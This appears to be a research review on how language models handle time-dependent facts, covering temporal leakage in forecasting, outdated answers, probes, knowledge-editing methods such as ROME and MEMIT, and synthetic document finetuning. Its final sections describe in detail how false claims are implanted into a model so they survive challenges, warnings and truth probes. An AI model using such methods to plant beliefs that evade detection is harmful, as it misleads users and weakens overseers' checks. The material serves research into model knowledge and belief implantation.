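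At least one model had relevant knowledge about a question in the "true ignorance" group. The question was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, cited a report from 25 November 2024 in its reasoning. Such knowledge improves scores on the later questions and narrows the gap, so the study may understate how much the models failed to ignore.

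Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, measured individual violations, which they call temporal leakage, in three models from 2024. For two of their four tasks, they first checked that a model knew the later fact, since a model can't leak what it doesn't know. The tasks were:

- predicting a large technology company's share price a year ahead, where a prediction within 3 per cent of the true price counted as leakage;
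- giving the exact date of an unpredictable event that was still in the future on the assumed date, where a correct date counted;
- listing facts about a Wikipedia topic, where a fact found only in the later version of the page counted;
- listing notable computer science papers, where a paper that appeared after the assumed date counted.

The table shows leakage rates in per cent. In every row but the first, the prompt included an instruction not to use later information.

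| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price, assumed date only | 86.6 | 86.6 | 36.2 |
| Share price | 7.2 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| Event one week ahead | 38.0 | 26.7 | 97.7 |
| Event one year ahead | 3.5 | 1.9 | 71.7 |
| Wikipedia facts | 10.2 | 20.8 | 14.0 |
| Research papers | 86.1 | 80.5 | 77.3 |

GPT-4o's improvement on share prices is misleading. With the instruction, the average gap between its forecasts and human analysts' rose from $72 to $491, so it avoided the true price largely by giving implausible prices. A model that reasoned well from the earlier date would have stayed close to the analysts' forecasts.

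Two of the other tasks also measure something besides leakage. A question about the date of a disaster already reveals that the disaster happened, so a model may answer helpfully instead of keeping to the assumed date. And a model may have learned a paper's contents without learning the month it appeared. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to check its own answers for information from after the assumed date, its leakage on events a week ahead fell to 20 per cent, so it could detect many of the violations it had just made.

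Li and colleagues leave open whether deleting the knowledge from the weights would work better than an instruction. They recommend testing forecasts only on events that happened after every model's cutoff. A test in October 2026 of a model whose data run to June 2026 can use only about three months of events.

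## Outdated answers and the newer facts behind them

A model that names a former office-holder as the current one may never have learned who took over, or it may have learned the newer name but still give the older one a higher probability. A developer has to supply the newer name in the first case, but rewording the question may be enough to bring it out in the second. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) warns that models that have memorised outdated medical knowledge can give harmful advice.

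### Missing, outweighed and invented facts

Suppose Birch has replaced Alder in an office, and a model fails to name Birch. There are three likely explanations:

- The newer fact is missing. The training data ended before the handover or mentioned Birch too rarely, so the model answers "Alder" even when the question gives a later date.
- The newer fact is outweighed. The model answers "Alder" to an undated question and "Birch" when the question gives a date after the handover.
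- The answer is invented. The model names someone who never held the office.

A correct answer to a question that specifies the date is good evidence that the model's weights contain the newer fact. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the fact is missing, because the model might have answered correctly with a different prompt.

A benchmark's answer key can be outdated too. If it still names Alder, an up-to-date model loses marks for answering "Birch". Jiang, Chang and colleagues examined five popular factuality benchmarks and eight models for this problem in *When Benchmarks Age*.

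### Parametric temporal conflict

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call the outweighed case parametric temporal conflict. Let q be a question, a_old the older answer, a_new the newer one, and c a cue that adds a date. A model has a conflict if

P(a_old | q) > P(a_new | q)

P(a_new | q, c) ≫ P(a_old | q, c)

As measured, the second condition only requires the newer answer to be more probable, by any margin. Hossain and colleagues compare average log probabilities per token, so that long names don't score lower than short ones merely because of their length.

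To exclude missing facts, they keep a record for a given model only if the newer answer's average log probability, with the date, is at least −3, or about 5 per cent per token. The filter is lenient because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict. If the first token has a probability of 0.1 per cent and the next two have 95 per cent each, the geometric mean is nearly 10 per cent, so the name passes even though the model would produce it less than once in a thousand attempts.

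The benchmark contains 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It covers heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. It includes only changes where the previous holder served at least 180 days. The undated prompt is "Who is the [role] of [subject]?", and the dated prompt begins with "As of" and a date from the new holder's time in office.

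Hossain and colleagues tested four open base models. All figures in the table are percentages. The share of preferences that moved from the newer name to the older one was calculated by subtracting published figures.

| Model | Prefers older name, no date | Prefers newer name, with date | Date moves preference to newer name | Date moves preference to older name | Conflicts among records that pass the filter |
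|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 47.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4 | 47.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0 | 49.7 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 50.5 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 10.3 |

Conflicts account for only a small part of the preference for older names. Llama preferred the older name in 54 per cent of all records, and including the date reversed about one in seven of these preferences. Even with the date, every model chose the newer name only about half the time, which is about what guessing would produce. The models had probably learned little about many of these offices.

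In Mistral and Llama, a date moved preferences towards the newer name more than twice as often as away from it. If the date only disturbed near-ties, it would move preferences in both directions equally often. That is roughly what happened in the smallest model, so some of its conflicts may be noise.

The newer name isn't always the current one. One record in the benchmark covers the 2012 change of French president from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande. Emmanuel Macron has held the office since 2017, so if a model ranks Sarkozy above Hollande when asked who is head of state, both answers are outdated.

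Which facts conflict depends heavily on the model. Of the 1,287 records in conflict in at least one model, only 6 were in conflict in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared 38. Hossain and colleagues suggest that agreement depends more on how recent the training data are than on model family. But Mistral and Llama also had more conflicts overall. In both pairs, the overlap is about five times what chance would produce, so the comparison doesn't favour either explanation.

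### What the interventions recover

Hossain and colleagues then tried several methods to make the models prefer the newer name in the conflicts that passed the filter. The table gives the percentage of conflicts each method reversed.

| Model | Date prefix | Instruction to be up to date | Activation patching | Single direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61 | 42 | 72 | 52 | 26 |
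| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78 | 28 | 85 | 62 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 | 15 | 82 | 29 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 19 | 82 | 38 | 31 |

The date prefix puts "In [date]:" before the undated question. Its success rate of 61 to 81 per cent is weaker evidence that the newer facts are present than it seems, because the definition of a conflict already guarantees most of it. A record counts as a conflict only if one dated wording reverses the preference, so the prefix tests whether a second dated wording does the same. In 19 to 39 per cent of cases it didn't, which means that those conflicts depend on phrasing.

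Patching copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the dated run into the undated run, one layer at a time. It had almost no effect in the first 60 per cent of the layers and worked best in the upper ones. In Llama, it worked best at the last layer. In the upper layers, the activation at this position already contains much of what determines the next word, so copying it also copies much of the dated answer. The result shows where the date's effect reaches the output, but not where the model stores its preference for the older name.

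For the single-direction test, Hossain and colleagues averaged the difference between dated and undated activations over the conflicts. They added a multiple of this average, Δ, to the undated activation:

h′ = h + αΔ

As a control, Hossain and colleagues added a random direction of the same length as Δ. Δ did much better than the control in the two Qwen models, but only slightly better in Mistral and Llama. The random direction alone reversed 18 to 31 per cent of conflicts, which means many conflicts must be close to ties. Δ also reversed 41 to 46 per cent when added at an early layer where patching did almost nothing, so the direction matters more than the layer, as they conclude.

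All these figures compare two supplied names. When the models wrote freely, they seldom named either holder. Llama named the newer holder in 1 per cent of its test conflicts with the date prefix, and the older holder in 5 per cent without it. The base models often wrote sentences such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." In most conflicts, the two names together had only a small share of the probability.

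### The right answer to an undated question

A text without a date could come from any year. If y is the year of writing, a base model that predicts well gives a name the probability

P(name | q) = Σ_y P(y | q) P(name | q, y)

Suppose 70 per cent of the undated texts containing this question come from Alder's years in office and 30 per cent from Birch's. When the prompt has no date, a predictor with a correct record of who held the office each year gives Alder a probability of 0.7 and Birch 0.3. When the prompt includes a date from Birch's time, it gives Birch a probability of 1. The predictor meets both conditions for a conflict even though its record is correct. An older answer from a base model may therefore only reflect how much text comes from each period.

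Hossain and colleagues also suspect that models favor older names because those names appear more often in training data, but they test this only indirectly, by comparing models. Counting the names in a public training corpus, such as OLMo's, would test it more directly. If the odds a model gives to two names follow the amount of undated text about each, the difference in text is enough to explain its preference for the older name.

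One result counts against this reading. Telling the models to give the "current, most up-to-date" fact should shift an ideal predictor towards later years, but it reversed only 15 to 42 per cent of conflicts. In Mistral and Llama, it did worse than a random direction. However, base models often follow instructions badly, so they may have failed to use the instruction rather than misjudged the date.

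An outdated answer is harder to justify from an instruction-tuned model, because a user who asks who holds an office normally means who holds it now. Adding a date to the system prompt may change the year the model gives as the current one without changing the year its other answers reflect. Questions that contain a year remove the ambiguity about which time is meant.

### Five kinds of answer

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used such questions to test six instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners from 2010 to 2026. They assigned each model a single cutoff, between September 2022 and June 2024, and compared its answers with the holders listed in Wikidata in April 2026.

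The comparison produces five main categories. "Changed" means the correct holder for the year in the question took over after the model's cutoff. The examples are from Llama-2, and the last two columns give the number of answers from two of the models.

| Category | Changed? | The model names | Example | Llama-2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 | 279 | 763 |
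| Anachronism | No | A wrong holder whose tenure ended before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020, instead of Sharp | 130 | 545 |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder whose tenure ended before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, instead of Luis Enrique | 190 | 71 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, instead of Shapiro | 165 | 56 |
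| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list of holders | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026, instead of Jelavić | 864 | 135 |

An outdated answer is most clearly due to a missing fact when the change came after the model's training cutoff. Josh Shapiro, for example, became governor after Llama-2's cutoff. Sharp already owned Dynabook before the cutoff, so Llama-2 either never learned about the sale or produced the older association even though the question gave the year. Llama-2 also named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain, which he left in December 2020. It could not have known who would be coach in 2026, but its training data could have included the coaches who succeeded him before the cutoff.

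On changed facts, all six models confabulated more often than they gave the two kinds of outdated answer combined, so outdated recall is not the typical failure of these small models. The margin was narrow in Gemma 2 9B, at 135 to 127. Between 46 and 76 per cent of each model's answers were wrong answers about unchanged facts, and the study used these only to balance the training data.

Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish stale recall from confabulation, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99. The probe reads the activation at the first token of the answer, when the model has already begun to write a name. It may therefore detect whether that name is familiar or closely associated with the club or company. The result for Qwen is also based on only 18 stale answers.

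The model's confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, stale or confabulated. Average entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, was 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. But the distributions overlap, and the model gave 31 per cent of stale answers with more confidence than the median correct one.

### How a year selects a name

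Only attention heads can move information between token positions in a transformer, so they must be involved when a year early in a prompt affects the name the model predicts at the end. In 2025 Yein Park and colleagues described "temporal heads", attention heads that language models use to recall time-specific facts.

Elbadry and colleagues traced the route by patching. They paired prompts that were identical except for the year, such as 2016 and 2024, and for which the right holder differed. They then copied activations from the run with the right year into the other run and measured

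recovery = (d_patched − d_other) / (d_right − d_other)

where d is how strongly the model favours the right holder over the other one. Zero means that the copied activation had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference.

In Llama-2, copying the activation at the year token restored the preference up to layer 15 but had almost no effect from layer 19. Between layers 16 and 19, recovery at the last token of the club's or country's name rose from 0.13 to 1.29. Elbadry and colleagues infer three steps:

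1. Attention heads in layers 6 to 15 write the year into the representation of the club or country.
2. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, select one of the stored holders in layers 16 to 19.
3. Attention heads in layers 29 to 31 carry the selected name to the position where the model predicts the next word.

Mistral followed a similar route. In the other four models, patching the club's or country's name had almost no effect, and the date's influence collected at the last position of the prompt. The experiment patched whole layers, so it shows the route but doesn't identify the individual attention heads.

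This mechanism would explain how adding a date to a question leads the model to give a newer name. The year changes which stored name the later layers select, and an undated question has no year for the attention heads to move.

### The drift probe and later events

Elbadry and colleagues make a stronger claim, that activations encode whether a fact has changed since the model was trained. They trained a drift probe on the same activations to separate changed facts from unchanged ones. No fact appeared in both the probe's training and test sets.

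The year in the question makes this task too easy. By definition, a question about a year before the cutoff can't be about a changed fact, so a probe can score well by detecting the year. The paper's first version, since retitled, reports an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98 without controlling for this. When Elbadry and colleagues restricted training and testing to years after each model's cutoff, the AUC was 0.83 to 0.95.

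However, the probe can't be detecting the change itself, because Llama-2's activations would be the same without it. Two worlds could be identical until September 2022, Llama-2's assigned cutoff, and then differ in whether a football club dismisses its coach in 2023. Llama-2 would have the same weights in both worlds. If a user asked in 2024 who coaches the club, its activations and the probe's score would also be the same, although the correct label would differ.

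The probe must be predicting changes from information available before the cutoff, or from the question. Expected turnover could be enough to make these predictions. Suppose half of the questions are about coaches, with a 50 per cent chance of a change each year, and half are about owners, with a 5 per cent chance. Equal numbers of questions ask about one, two and three years after the cutoff. Ranking the questions only by role and year gives an AUC of about 0.87, which is within the range of the drift probe. None of the study's baselines uses only role and year.

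Known term lengths provide more information. Tom Wolf became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2015 and could serve only two consecutive terms, so training data up to 2022 could be enough to infer that he would be out of office by 2024. The name itself may also help, since the probe reads its first token.

A probe that responded only to the names of former holders would give anachronisms and stale recall similar scores. In all six models, the actual probe scored stale recall clearly higher, which rules out that explanation. The probe could still be responding to expected turnover, because the two categories also differ in which offices and years they involve.

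Elbadry and colleagues answer such objections mainly by comparing models with different cutoffs. They selected facts that changed between the two cutoffs and asked both models the same questions. Across 12 pairs of models, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher drift score in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of comparisons. They argue that this rules out every explanation based on the input.

The two models' probes can score the same question differently without any information about the particular office, because each probe is trained on labels that depend on its own model's cutoff. The year 2025 is more than two years after Llama-2's cutoff but less than two years after Gemma 2's, and each probe can learn how likely a change is between its model's cutoff and a given year. Repeating the comparison with facts that did not change between the cutoffs would test this. If Llama-2 still scored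 higher, the probes would be responding largely to the date.

Using a single cutoff per model also makes the labels less accurate for models with the partial cutoffs that Pęzik and colleagues describe. If a model's knowledge of football ends a year before its assigned cutoff, a change of coach during that year is labeled as known even though the model never learned of it.

Elbadry and colleagues also argue that drift is independent of correctness and uncertainty, because the three probes' directions are nearly perpendicular. But nearly perpendicular directions between trained probes are weak evidence that the properties are independent, because the correctness and uncertainty probes were nearly perpendicular to each other even though those two properties are related.

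The models seem to make little use of a related direction, the average difference between stale and correct answers. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2 and fewer than 10 per cent of those from Mistral and Llama-3.1. Adding a very large multiple of it lowered the outdated name's score and, in most models, raised the current holder's. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that this direction encodes competition between holders rather than staleness specifically, which is a weaker claim than saying the model registers later changes.

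Researchers could test whether the drift probe does more than forecast by matching offices on type, year and time since the last change, then comparing unexpected departures, such as sudden deaths, with cases where the officeholder stayed. A forecast from before the cutoff should not separate the two groups. Such a forecast could still be useful, because a system could use it to look up answers about offices that have probably changed hands.

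### Why one probe succeeds and another fails

Hossain and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect conflicts from a model's activation on the undated question. The probe's AUC was only 0.47 to 0.66 on offices that weren't in its training data. This result is consistent with the drift probe's success because the two probes predict different things.

The drift probe predicts whether an office has changed hands since a certain date, which depends partly on the kind of office and the year in the question. In Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, every office has changed hands, and the undated question contains no year. Their probe predicts whether adding a date would reverse the model's preference between two names, which depends on how strongly that model associates each name with the office. It also reads the last token of the question, before the model begins to answer. Adding a date reversed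 the preference in only 2 to 7 per cent of the test records.

The probe's errors suggest that it learned which kinds of office tend to have conflicts, but not which individual facts do. In Mistral, it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the heads of state and 26 per cent of the chief executives without a conflict, but only 6 to 13 per cent in the other three groups. Conflicts are most common among heads of state and chief executives.

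A system can detect a conflict without a probe by asking the model the question twice, once with a suitable date and once without, and comparing the answers. If both answers give the older name, the model may lack the newer fact or may have failed to retrieve it despite the date, so the system has to look the answer up.

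## Editing a fact, and what should change with it

If a model names a company's former chief executive as the current one, a developer can try to change the weights so that it gives the new name. Researchers can also use such a knowledge edit as an experiment, by checking which other answers change. If the model has a connected picture of the world, its answer to "Where was the company's chief executive born?" should change too, whereas if it stores separate sentences, that answer should stay the same.

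Editing a fact tests how a model's answers depend on one another, which is not quite the same as testing whether they track the world. When a real company changes its chief executive, journalists also write about the newcomer's career and the predecessor's departure. A model that stored every sentence separately could learn many of the consequences from those articles. An edit supplies only the changed fact, so the model has to work out the consequences itself.

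### What a new chief executive changes

Suppose Birch replaces Alder as chief executive of Corvane, an invented company that makes pumps. Roi Cohen and colleagues call the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects". Their paper, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for these effects. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the benchmark's six categories of test, which apply to Corvane roughly as follows.

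| Question | Right answer after the change | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the Corvane Pump Company? | Birch, because this is Corvane's full name | Subject aliasing |
| What is Birch's job? | Chief executive of Corvane | Logical generalisation |
| Where was Corvane's chief executive born? | Birch's birthplace | Compositionality I |
| Who runs the company that makes the C4 pump? | Birch, if Corvane makes it | Compositionality II |
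| Where is Corvane's head office? | The same as before | Relation specificity |
| Which charity does Birch chair? | The same as before, because a new post need not end an old one | Preservation |
| Who runs Corvane's main competitor? | The same as before | Left to other benchmarks |
| Who ran Corvane last year? | Alder | None |

Some questions remain open, such as whether Alder keeps a seat on the board. The last row is a problem for the usual way of describing an edit. Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object, and an edit replaces o with a new object o*. The triple has no date, so it doesn't distinguish a succession from a correction. If the record was wrong and Birch had been in charge all along, the answer about last year should change too.

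Most studies score edits on three measures, which *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines. Reliability is whether the model gives the new answer, generality is whether it still gives it when the question is reworded, and locality is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. A model could score perfectly on all three and still give Alder's birthplace when asked where Corvane's chief executive was born.

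### How ROME and MEMIT change a weight matrix

The best-known editing method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. They first looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact, with a form of activation patching called causal tracing:

1. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the activations.
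2. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the model much less likely to answer "Seattle".
3. They repeated the noisy run and restored one recorded activation at a time, to see which ones made "Seattle" more likely again.

In GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

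ROME treats one matrix W in such a layer as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. The key k* for Corvane is the average input to W at the last token of the name, over a set of short random texts that end with it. To find the new value v*, a search procedure looks for the output that makes the model predict "Birch", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Corvane is a". ROME then replaces W with

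Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C = KKᵀ summarises the keys K that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output moves by

(v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The side effects of an edit therefore depend on how much other keys overlap with k*. Suppose C is the identity matrix, Corvane's key is (1, 0) and its competitor's is (0.6, 0.8). The competitor's output then moves by 60 per cent of the change meant for Corvane, even though Birch's appointment implies nothing about the competitor. Using C⁻¹ reduces this interference by steering the update away from directions that many keys share. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues more generally that unwanted side effects come from correlations in a model's internal space.

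MEMIT, a successor by Meng and others, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the desired outputs as the columns of V₁, the update to one layer is

Ŵ = W + (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

with C scaled to set how strongly the old associations count. This is a least-squares compromise between the new pairs and the old ones. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts the update to directions in which the keys from a large body of reference text have almost no component, so that the outputs for those keys barely change.

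Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9 per cent of cases, and in 99.1 per cent with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the original answer was more probable in 78.9 per cent of cases, down from 83.0 per cent before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, this figure was only 10.3 per cent.

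These scores from 2022 come from single edits and only compare the probabilities of two answers. Meng and colleagues also found that the edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it names for Seattle, so changing both takes two edits. Similarly, editing the model's answer to "Who runs Corvane?" would leave its answer to "What is Birch's job?" unchanged.

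### Tracing a fact and choosing where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found little correlation between where causal tracing locates a fact and where edits work, though the two should match if tracing finds where a model stores the fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the paper compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of the new answer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. Edits at the layers ROME and MEMIT use still worked, even though tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere.

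Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. But ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer they tested except the last. The last layer's failures probably account for much of the 94.7 per cent, and the near-perfect scores elsewhere left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues partly address this problem by reporting the same pattern with other editing methods, measures and models. They also found that tracing was related to success in one variant of the task, where the edit had to restore the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

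This may be because every layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh the others. An edit can therefore override a fact without removing it, which makes a successful edit poor evidence that the model stored the fact at that layer. Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, edits generalised best at roughly the layers that tracing picked out, but Hase and colleagues found that this agreement doesn't hold for individual facts.

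### Testing the consequences

Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often failed to make the further changes that an edit implies. Simply stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, did best on RippleEdits. The models could therefore draw some consequences from a fact in the prompt that they didn't draw when the same fact was edited into their weights.

The questions in MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, take two, three or four steps from the edited fact. *RIPPLECOT* summarises MQuAKE and RippleEdits as showing that performance falls as the number of steps grows, and reports that models did worst on the two-step compositionality questions in RippleEdits. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead calls logical generalisation the most challenging category. Performance would fall with more steps even in a well-connected model, if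 it sometimes made mistakes. A model that gets each step right nine times in ten would get four steps right only about 66 per cent of the time. A fair test would compare these results with results on questions of the same length about unedited facts.

These scores also come from small numbers of edits, whereas a model in use would need thousands. *EtCon* (2025) evaluated long series of edits under conditions meant to resemble real use. Its method fine-tunes the model on the new facts, then consolidates them with reinforcement learning. The next table gives the average score of this method and of the best competing method, calculated from the published margins.

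| Model and method | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, *EtCon* | 51.5 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best competitor | 12.5 | 13.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, *EtCon* | 55.6 | 48.2 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, best competitor | 20.5 | 40.3 | 32.5 |

The competitors scored far below the near-perfect results of 2022. *EtCon*'s own method scored only 24.2 to 33.6 per cent on locality, so it also did considerable damage to unrelated knowledge.

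High locality can also be misleading, because a method that changes nothing has perfect locality. *HiEdit* (2026) made 8,000 edits one after another and found that the competing methods with high locality on CounterFact had largely failed to make the edits. Scores can also drop over a much shorter series. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), the new method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 edits to 59.2 per cent after 40.

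Other recent studies report milder losses. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) changes activations instead of the original weights, and found only a moderate loss when it added facts one at a time instead of together. But it added them in small clusters and reset the model after each cluster, so the result is weak evidence about thousands of edits in a row. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduced new facts through stories and trained the model on questions that take several steps to answer. Performance on earlier edits declined only modestly over five batches, and the stories helped with every dataset and training method tested.

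### Forty thousand documents about a false claim

Synthetic document finetuning takes the idea of a background story much further. A language model writes thousands of documents that all presuppose a claim, and the developer trains another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with other methods on what they call belief depth, which has three criteria:

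- generality, or whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it;
- robustness, or whether the model keeps to the claim when it examines its own answer or someone challenges it;
- internal representation, or whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

They used 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Claims | Example | What contradicts it |
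|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the actual vote |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

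For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background and implications. They then tried three ways of implanting the claim in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually with one claim per model.

For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the experimenters kept the best one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence facts and rewrote each as a change from one object to another. For synthetic document finetuning, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Each synthetic document began with a short marker that the model wasn't trained to predict. Without the marker and the web texts, the model tended to bring up the claim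 when answering unrelated questions.

### Indirect consequences

The experimenters tested generality by asking for things that a false claim would affect, without mentioning the claim. One false claim was that professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes, when the standard is 350°F. For this claim, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the experimenters left out ambiguous answers.

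Prompting and synthetic documents led the model to use most claims in such tasks, although less so for egregious ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It sometimes implanted one aspect of a claim but didn't produce a coherent set of answers, and adding more rewordings of each fact didn't consistently help.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had generated them. When the documents were all paraphrases of one description, the model still answered direct questions in line with the claim, but it did much worse on indirect ones. Varied documents may help because they connect the claim to more of what the model already knows, or because they state more of the consequences outright and leave the model less to work out.

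The published transcripts partly support the second explanation. One claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the trained model recommended it and cited the invented researchers, hedge fund and 23 per cent improvement from the original description. The answer used the claim where it was relevant, but it also recited the text. The model also answered in line with the claims equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, which is harder to explain as recitation because all the training documents were in English.

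*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, found a narrower effect. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of models' answers to directly related questions, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or loosely related questions. The study measured attitudes to broad subjects, while Slocum and colleagues measured specific factual claims, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that wide generalisation is not automatic.

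### Challenges and probes

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The model trained on synthetic documents kept to most of the claims, but not to some of the egregious ones.

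The methods produced different results on the false claim that Kansas voters had passed the amendment. Voters rejected it, with 59 per cent against. After the warning about false training, the model trained on documents still answered that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. The prompted model no longer made the claim, and the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the true result.

More reasoning made almost no difference. With up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B switched positions while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. Across model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted six of the claims at least as readily as smaller ones. GPT-4.1, a commercial model that the experimenters trained on synthetic conversations instead, accepted them strongly.

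One kind of challenge, a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, did substantially reduce the trained model's agreement with the false claims. But when the search returned a detailed account of the false version, the original model's agreement rose by about as much for most kinds of claim. Both models seem to have followed the search result whether it was true or not.

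For the third criterion, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements. They applied it to models that had been given false claims through prompting or training on documents. The probe classified most of these claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. The prompted model gave up its claims easily when challenged, so the probe result is not enough to show a stable belief.

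In a stricter test, experimenters implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects with no implanted claims. They trained linear probes on 59 of these 60 cases to classify statements about the remaining one. They included the true claims so that a probe could not succeed merely by detecting synthetic training. The probes identified most of the false claims but could not distinguish the most plausible ones from ordinary knowledge. They missed all five false claims from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five recent ones from before it.

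Slocum and colleagues broke one such probe's direction into simpler features. Some responded to false statements or hypothetical scenarios, but others responded to how normal or conventional something was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text did, so the probe may have detected their style.

### Dependence on text, and what resists it

The Kansas vote stayed the same throughout, and the model's answer changed only because the documents did. The trained model carried the false answer into related tasks and kept it when challenged, and in the stricter test a probe sometimes classified it as knowledge. An answer can therefore be well integrated with a model's other answers and still depend entirely on text. The same process could make a model accept a true report of a real change, so how deeply it accepts a claim doesn't show whether the claim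 is true.

The reliability of the documents also had surprisingly little effect on whether the model accepted their claims. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning reduced acceptance of egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model identified the documents as false when asked. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions instead of invented ones made no difference either. The experimenters prevented acceptance across all classes of claim only when they used synthetic conversations with an explicit instruction to pretend that the claim was true.

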